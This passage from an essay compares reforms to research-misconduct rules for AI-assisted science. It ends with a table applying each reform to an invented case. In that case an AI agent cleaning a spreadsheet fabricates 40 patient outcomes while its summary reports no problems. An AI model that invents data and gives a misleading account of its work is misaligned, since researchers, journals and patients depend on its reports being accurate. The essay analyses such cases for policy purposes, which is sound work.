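The main difficulty with her proposal is that nobody has finished that job. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes a consultation whose participants agreed that disclosure should let a reader in the same field judge whether AI might have affected the work's reliability. They had not settled where in a paper the disclosure should go. Punishing people under a rule that nobody has written down would invite the complaint that Schnell's defenders made at Dartmouth.

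In 2024, a group of experts called for a Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of AI in Science, which could keep standards up to date (Korsen, 2024, *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity*). Institutions can also write their own rules. Aalto Data Agents' *Research Integrity, Authorship & Policies* already lists hiding the use of AI as an integrity violation, alongside self-plagiarism and selective citation. One Chinese journal requires authors to sign an agreement not to invent or conceal information about their AI use, its editor Wu Di told Xu (2026, *AI让论文更好写，学术诚信如何“不掉链子”*).

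The effect of reform depends largely on which standard the community picks. In the invented case, a duty to compare a sample of the agent's output with the original records would have exposed the 40 false outcomes, while a duty to disclose AI-generated figures would have done nothing. The university could also prove a breach of the comparison duty by asking the postdoc for the comparison.

### When failing to check counts as reckless

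In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) propose keeping the American standard of recklessness but applying it more strictly, so that a researcher who uses AI without reviewing its output counts as reckless. Resnik and Hosseini had defended this view in March, arguing that these tools are well known to invent things.

This comes close to allowing a finding based on negligence alone. ORI wants evidence that the respondent knew of the risk in the particular circumstances. On the stricter reading, the tools' reputation would be enough to show that the respondent knew of the risk, and the failure to check would be enough to show indifference to it. A university could then make a finding against a postdoc who had heard only general warnings, which it probably cannot do now.

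Resnik and colleagues expect some researchers to call this punitive, since universities do not usually hold lead researchers fully responsible for what their students and staff do wrong. They answer that the alternative, in which nobody is responsible, is "morally indefensible". But this reply shows only that somebody must answer for the paper, not that somebody deserves blame, since an innocent author can answer for a paper.

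It is also unclear how much checking would be enough. A postdoc who compared five of the 200 patients with the hospital files would have found nothing wrong about one time in three. Resnik and colleagues concede that charging a scientist over an agent's fabrication would be unprecedented, and they ask for clear guidance on the difference between reckless and negligent use. If HHS wants to hold careless researchers responsible, it would be simpler to adopt a gross negligence standard, as Denmark and Sweden do. Committees would then not have to infer what a researcher knew from what everyone is supposed to know.

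### False references, whatever the reason

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) is stricter about references than Resnik and Hosseini are. It classes any unverified insertion of a non-existent work as citation fabrication, regardless of the author's intentions or the role of the reference. It treats this as equivalent to falsification, which the computing and engineering societies IEEE and ACM recognise as misconduct. It cites scans by the detection company GPTZero, which found 50 submissions to one leading AI conference with hallucinated citations that reviewers had not flagged, and more than 100 such citations in another conference's published papers.

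Ignoring fault is less harsh for references than it would be for data, because a non-existent work in the final list is nearly proof that nobody tried to look it up. The exceptions are references that somebody else garbled after the author had checked them, as the Norwegian supervisor suspected a language-editing firm had done, though even then the author could have checked the proofs.

The objection to a single rule is that it would treat an author with one garbled footnote like an author who invented the evidence for a drug review. Resnik and Hosseini want universities to fit the penalty to the nature, degree and frequency of the offence. They also want publishers to invest in software that finds hallucinated citations and, where appropriate, to report those citations to the author's institution. It would be sensible for journals to reject or correct every paper with a false reference,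 whatever the cause, and for universities to establish the cause before punishing anyone. Even trivial cases need correcting because other authors copy false citations into later papers, as an editor named Yan said in a panel discussion recorded in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026).

### Graded responses

In June 2026, the publisher Frontiers argued in *AI in research* that not every AI-related issue should be treated as misconduct. An essay in Times Higher Education, *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety*, describes how this might work. Authors would state which tool they used, for what task and how they checked the output. Reviewers would judge the argument and evidence instead of guessing who wrote the prose, and editors would intervene when the stated process did not match the article.

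The proposed reforms aim partly to stop researchers from hiding their use of AI. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), a study of editors in health professions education, recommends that journals be more open about their non-punitive stance so that authors feel safe disclosing AI use.

Grading requires a way to tell serious cases from minor ones. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) proposes sorting them by task, separating low-risk assistance such as correcting grammar from high-risk substitution such as generating experimental claims. Gao Yandong, a researcher at a public policy institute in Zhejiang, told Xu that it is better to ask whether AI replaced work the author should have done and whether it misled anyone. In Gao's view, using AI to help analyse data breaks no rule if the data are real, the method is appropriate and the results are verifiable.

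Gao's test works better in the invented case. The agent made up a fifth of the outcomes while cleaning a spreadsheet, a task that sounds low-risk. A journal that sorted cases by task might barely have looked at the paper.

Tang, in *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct*, is much stricter, holding that any attempt to obscure how AI shaped a paper's ideas or analysis would misrepresent the research. A graded system can partly address this concern by treating deliberate concealment as more serious than an oversight. A more practical objection is that grading takes time editors do not have. Xu reports that at IOP Publishing, which belongs to the British physics society, submissions rose 55% in three years while the share fit to send to reviewers fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. Editors under that pressure may prefer one rule for every case. Xie, another member of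 the editors' panel, thinks journals can neither prevent nor reliably police AI use and should judge the scholarship on its merits. That approach can filter out weak papers but may miss invented data, which can look like strong scholarship.

### Records kept during the work

Committees often cannot establish what happened because nobody kept the evidence. *Disclosure is not documentation* (Cwik, 2026) proposes two levels of record. A short note would be enough for limited language polishing. Researchers who used AI for coding, analysis, literature synthesis or drafting would record the task, the tool, the type of input, the prompts, what they did with the output and how a person verified it. They could redact the record or keep it private where it concerned patients.

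In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) calls for a short record, written during the research, of the choices that AI shaped. Trattner is concerned that AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, and that a line in the acknowledgements does not reveal this influence.

*A practical risk framework for large language model use* rejects comprehensive logging as "neither practical nor necessary". It considers it enough for researchers to describe what the model did and how they verified it, and to publish the exact prompt only where readers could not evaluate the work without it. This is a good argument against asking people to write down every chat, but a much weaker one against keeping an agent's log, which the software writes automatically and the laboratory only has to store.

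A researcher's own record has a different weakness, because people can record only what they noticed. The postdoc would have truthfully written that an agent cleaned the file and that its summary reported no problems, but would have omitted the 40 invented outcomes. A committee therefore needs both the log, to see what happened to the data, and the researcher's record, to see what the researcher checked. Having to fill in "how a person verified it" might also have prompted the postdoc to check.

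Cwik has not yet tested the framework. Neither kind of record does much good if losing it has no consequence, but HHS has already rejected presuming misconduct when records are missing. The alternative is to treat losing a required log as a breach in itself, with a smaller penalty than misconduct carries, which fits Spector-Bagdady's approach.

### Somebody who can explain the result

When several people sign a paper, each may assume that another has checked what the AI did. Resnik and colleagues want a human contributor to take responsibility for the accuracy and validity of whatever an AI agent contributes. In a panel discussion described in Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI*, Professor Morgan-Thomas argued that people should not put their names to a conclusion if they cannot explain where it came from or revise it under scrutiny. A journal could combine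 the two ideas by printing the name of the person who vouches for the agent's work.

A capable enough AI agent may do so much of the research that no human has contributed enough to be an author. To prevent this, Resnik and colleagues would require people to take part from the beginning. Failing that, a person could contribute afterwards by auditing the data or reproducing an experiment. They argue that efficiency should not come at the expense of rigour and accountability, in reply to the objection that human involvement defeats the purpose of using an agent. In the Verona Declaration, Zerbato similarly argues that even if output becomes boundless, science can accept only as much as people can scrutinise.

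A named person who vouches for an AI agent's work can be questioned about it, but blaming that person is harder to justify. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists control over the outcome among the conditions for responsibility, and someone who vouches for weeks of an agent's work may have had very little control over it. The other authors might also become less careful once one of them had vouched for the work. Journals should therefore keep their rule of joint accountability and add the named person to it, and a false statement should lead to questions before punishment.

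### What the BEYOND guidelines would change

Universities investigate their researchers without having to examine their own part in what went wrong. *BEYOND Guidelines for Preventing and Addressing Research Misconduct* (Bernabe, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), written as part of a project funded by the European Commission, addresses this by tracing misconduct to the interaction of individuals with incentives, workplace cultures and organisational structures, rather than to a few "bad apples". Responsibility therefore falls on institutions, funders and publishers as well as researchers.

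The guidelines ask institutions to handle allegations fairly, independently, promptly and proportionately, to protect whistleblowers, and to guard against politically motivated complaints. They also ask institutions to learn from each case and to offer training whose effects are evaluated. The guidelines cover misconduct in general, but these recommendations suit AI errors, which can recur wherever people use the same tool. A university that learned from the colleague's letter would check for the same fault in its other laboratories that used the agent.

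Bernabe and colleagues also accept that a researcher found guilty may return to work where appropriate, with mentoring and chances to rebuild trust. Ke's three years of supervised research partly serve this purpose, although ORI designed the plan to protect federally funded research. The case for allowing a return is stronger for someone who trusted a tool too much than for someone who forged images.

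If everyone shares responsibility, no one may be held responsible, as with the eight invented references in the Danish grant application. Bernabe and colleagues say they want to combine individual and institutional responsibility, which is right in principle, but guidelines carry no penalties. A funder would have to make some of them a condition of its grants, for example by requiring a university to show that it had trained a laboratory before supplying it with an AI agent.

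### Non-use as the default

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, starts from the assumption that its members will not use generative AI. Under its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity*, published in October 2026, members who want to use a tool should consider alternatives, including asking a colleague, and write down their main reasons for using it. The lab strongly questions using AI to generate hypotheses or synthesise findings, and regards heavy use as "wholly unacceptable" in its own work. It is more open to AI-written code if the researcher has set the design.

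Some of the lab's reasons, such as environmental harm and the exploitation of workers, are unrelated to false results. Its concern about integrity is that the more a model does, the harder it is to establish what the researcher contributed and to rule out accidental plagiarism. The lab applies the statement only to itself and invites others to reflect, so it is not proposing a new offence.

Its approach to code would have helped the postdoc. If the postdoc had designed the cleaning procedure and asked only for a script to carry it out, any line that filled blank cells would have been visible in a file short enough to check. A postdoc who had noted in the written reasons that agents sometimes invent data would have been more likely to check, but failing to check would then have given the university good evidence of recklessness.

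The best argument against a default of non-use is that it burdens some researchers more than others. Cwik notes that AI translation and editing can reduce barriers for researchers who write in a second language. Replication Index's *Is Using AI in Science Really “Research Misconduct”* (2025), a blog post that answers critics of AI in science, recommends "Education, not prohibition" for people who use the tools uncritically. The lab could reply that it permits uses that somebody has justified. That is workable for a small group that studies AI critically, but across a large university people would probably end up writing the justifications without thinking.

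### Duties for the companies

The broadest demand on companies came before most of this debate, in a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The letter, which Spector-Bagdady quotes, called for "liability for AI-caused harm" and for watermarks that help to distinguish real from synthetic material. Both would be useful in research. The Doubao watermark, for example, drew attention to the Lanzhou paper. Spreadsheet numbers cannot easily carry a hidden mark, but an agent could label every cell it fills in.

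UK CORI's *The Concordat to Support Research Integrity and Generative AI* (2025) asks researchers and the developers of AI tools to build lasting networks so that developers learn what research needs. Resnik and colleagues also propose giving each AI agent a tracking number, like those that identify individual researchers, so that anyone could check whether it had been linked to a particular kind of error. They acknowledge that constant updates make it hard to say whether an agent is still the same one. Even so, a public record of faults would make it difficult for a company to claim that it had not known about them.

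Companies could also change how their models behave. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) examines whether guidance on responsible research makes models better at refusing. It also cites a study by Gupta and colleagues in which 24% of 50 AI-generated research documents borrowed substantially from existing work without proper acknowledgement. A company could check for such borrowing before delivering a document, so that each customer doesn't have to.

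*AI and authorship* takes the opposing position that human authors should be "solely accountable" for everything they submit. That is a good rule for readers, who need one place to take their questions. But it does not settle who should pay when a tool hides what it did. A court could make a company pay without relieving any author of the duty to correct the paper.

### Which reforms fit together

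Written standards, records and training depend on one another. A university can enforce a standard more easily if researchers must keep records, and more fairly if it has taught them the standard. The three reforms together would also reduce the need for a stricter reading of recklessness. A postdoc who had learned that AI agents fill gaps with invented values would know of the risk, as HHS's current definition requires.

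Graded responses are compatible with standards set in advance, as long as breaking a standard is not automatically misconduct. Universities could place most breaches in a lesser category, like Denmark's questionable research practice. Journals could correct every false reference without determining fault, and universities could still grade their own responses. But the view that leaving AI output unchecked is always reckless conflicts with the Frontiers position, because it would turn the most common kind of carelessness into possible misconduct.

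The proposals conflict most sharply over disclosure. Spector-Bagdady would act on a missing disclosure alone, whereas many editors hope that a non-punitive approach will encourage authors to disclose. A compromise would be to act only where the rule was clear, and to spare authors who supply the missing information before being asked.

A single laboratory can make not using AI its default under any of the other reforms, but a funder could hardly require this while also trying to make disclosure of AI use feel normal. Holding AI companies liable is compatible with all the other reforms except the strictest reading of sole human accountability.

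### The invented case under each reform

The table uses the version of the case that existing rules handle worst, in which the postdoc never saw the 40 blanks, had heard only general warnings about AI, skimmed the agent's summary and checked nothing.

| Rule | Who would answer | For what | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US rules | All the authors, to the journal; probably nobody for misconduct | The false paper | Hospital files with no outcome for 40 patients; a misconduct finding would also need evidence that the postdoc knew of the risk |
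| Standards set in advance | The postdoc | Skipping a required check | The written standard and the lack of any comparison with the hospital files |
| Unchecked output as reckless | The postdoc | Fabrication | The false values, the missing check and the tools' reputation for inventing things |
| Penalties for false references regardless of fault | Nobody, if the paper's references are real | Nothing | For a false reference, a search that fails to find the work |
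| Graded responses | The postdoc, and perhaps the supervisor | Careless reporting, probably with a correction and training | The false values and how much care each person took |
| Records kept during the work | The postdoc | An incomplete record, or a lost log | The record itself, compared with the log if it survives |
| Somebody who can explain the result | Whoever vouched for the agent's work | Being unable to say where 40 outcomes came from | That person's answers |
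| BEYOND guidelines | The university, alongside the postdoc | Poor training, or failing to learn from the case | Training and purchasing records, though no penalty follows |
| Non-use as the default | The postdoc, to the laboratory | Using the agent without a considered reason | The lack of written reasons |
| Liability for companies | The company, to anyone the paper harmed | Filling in values without reporting them | The log, the summary and a link between the false paper and the harm |
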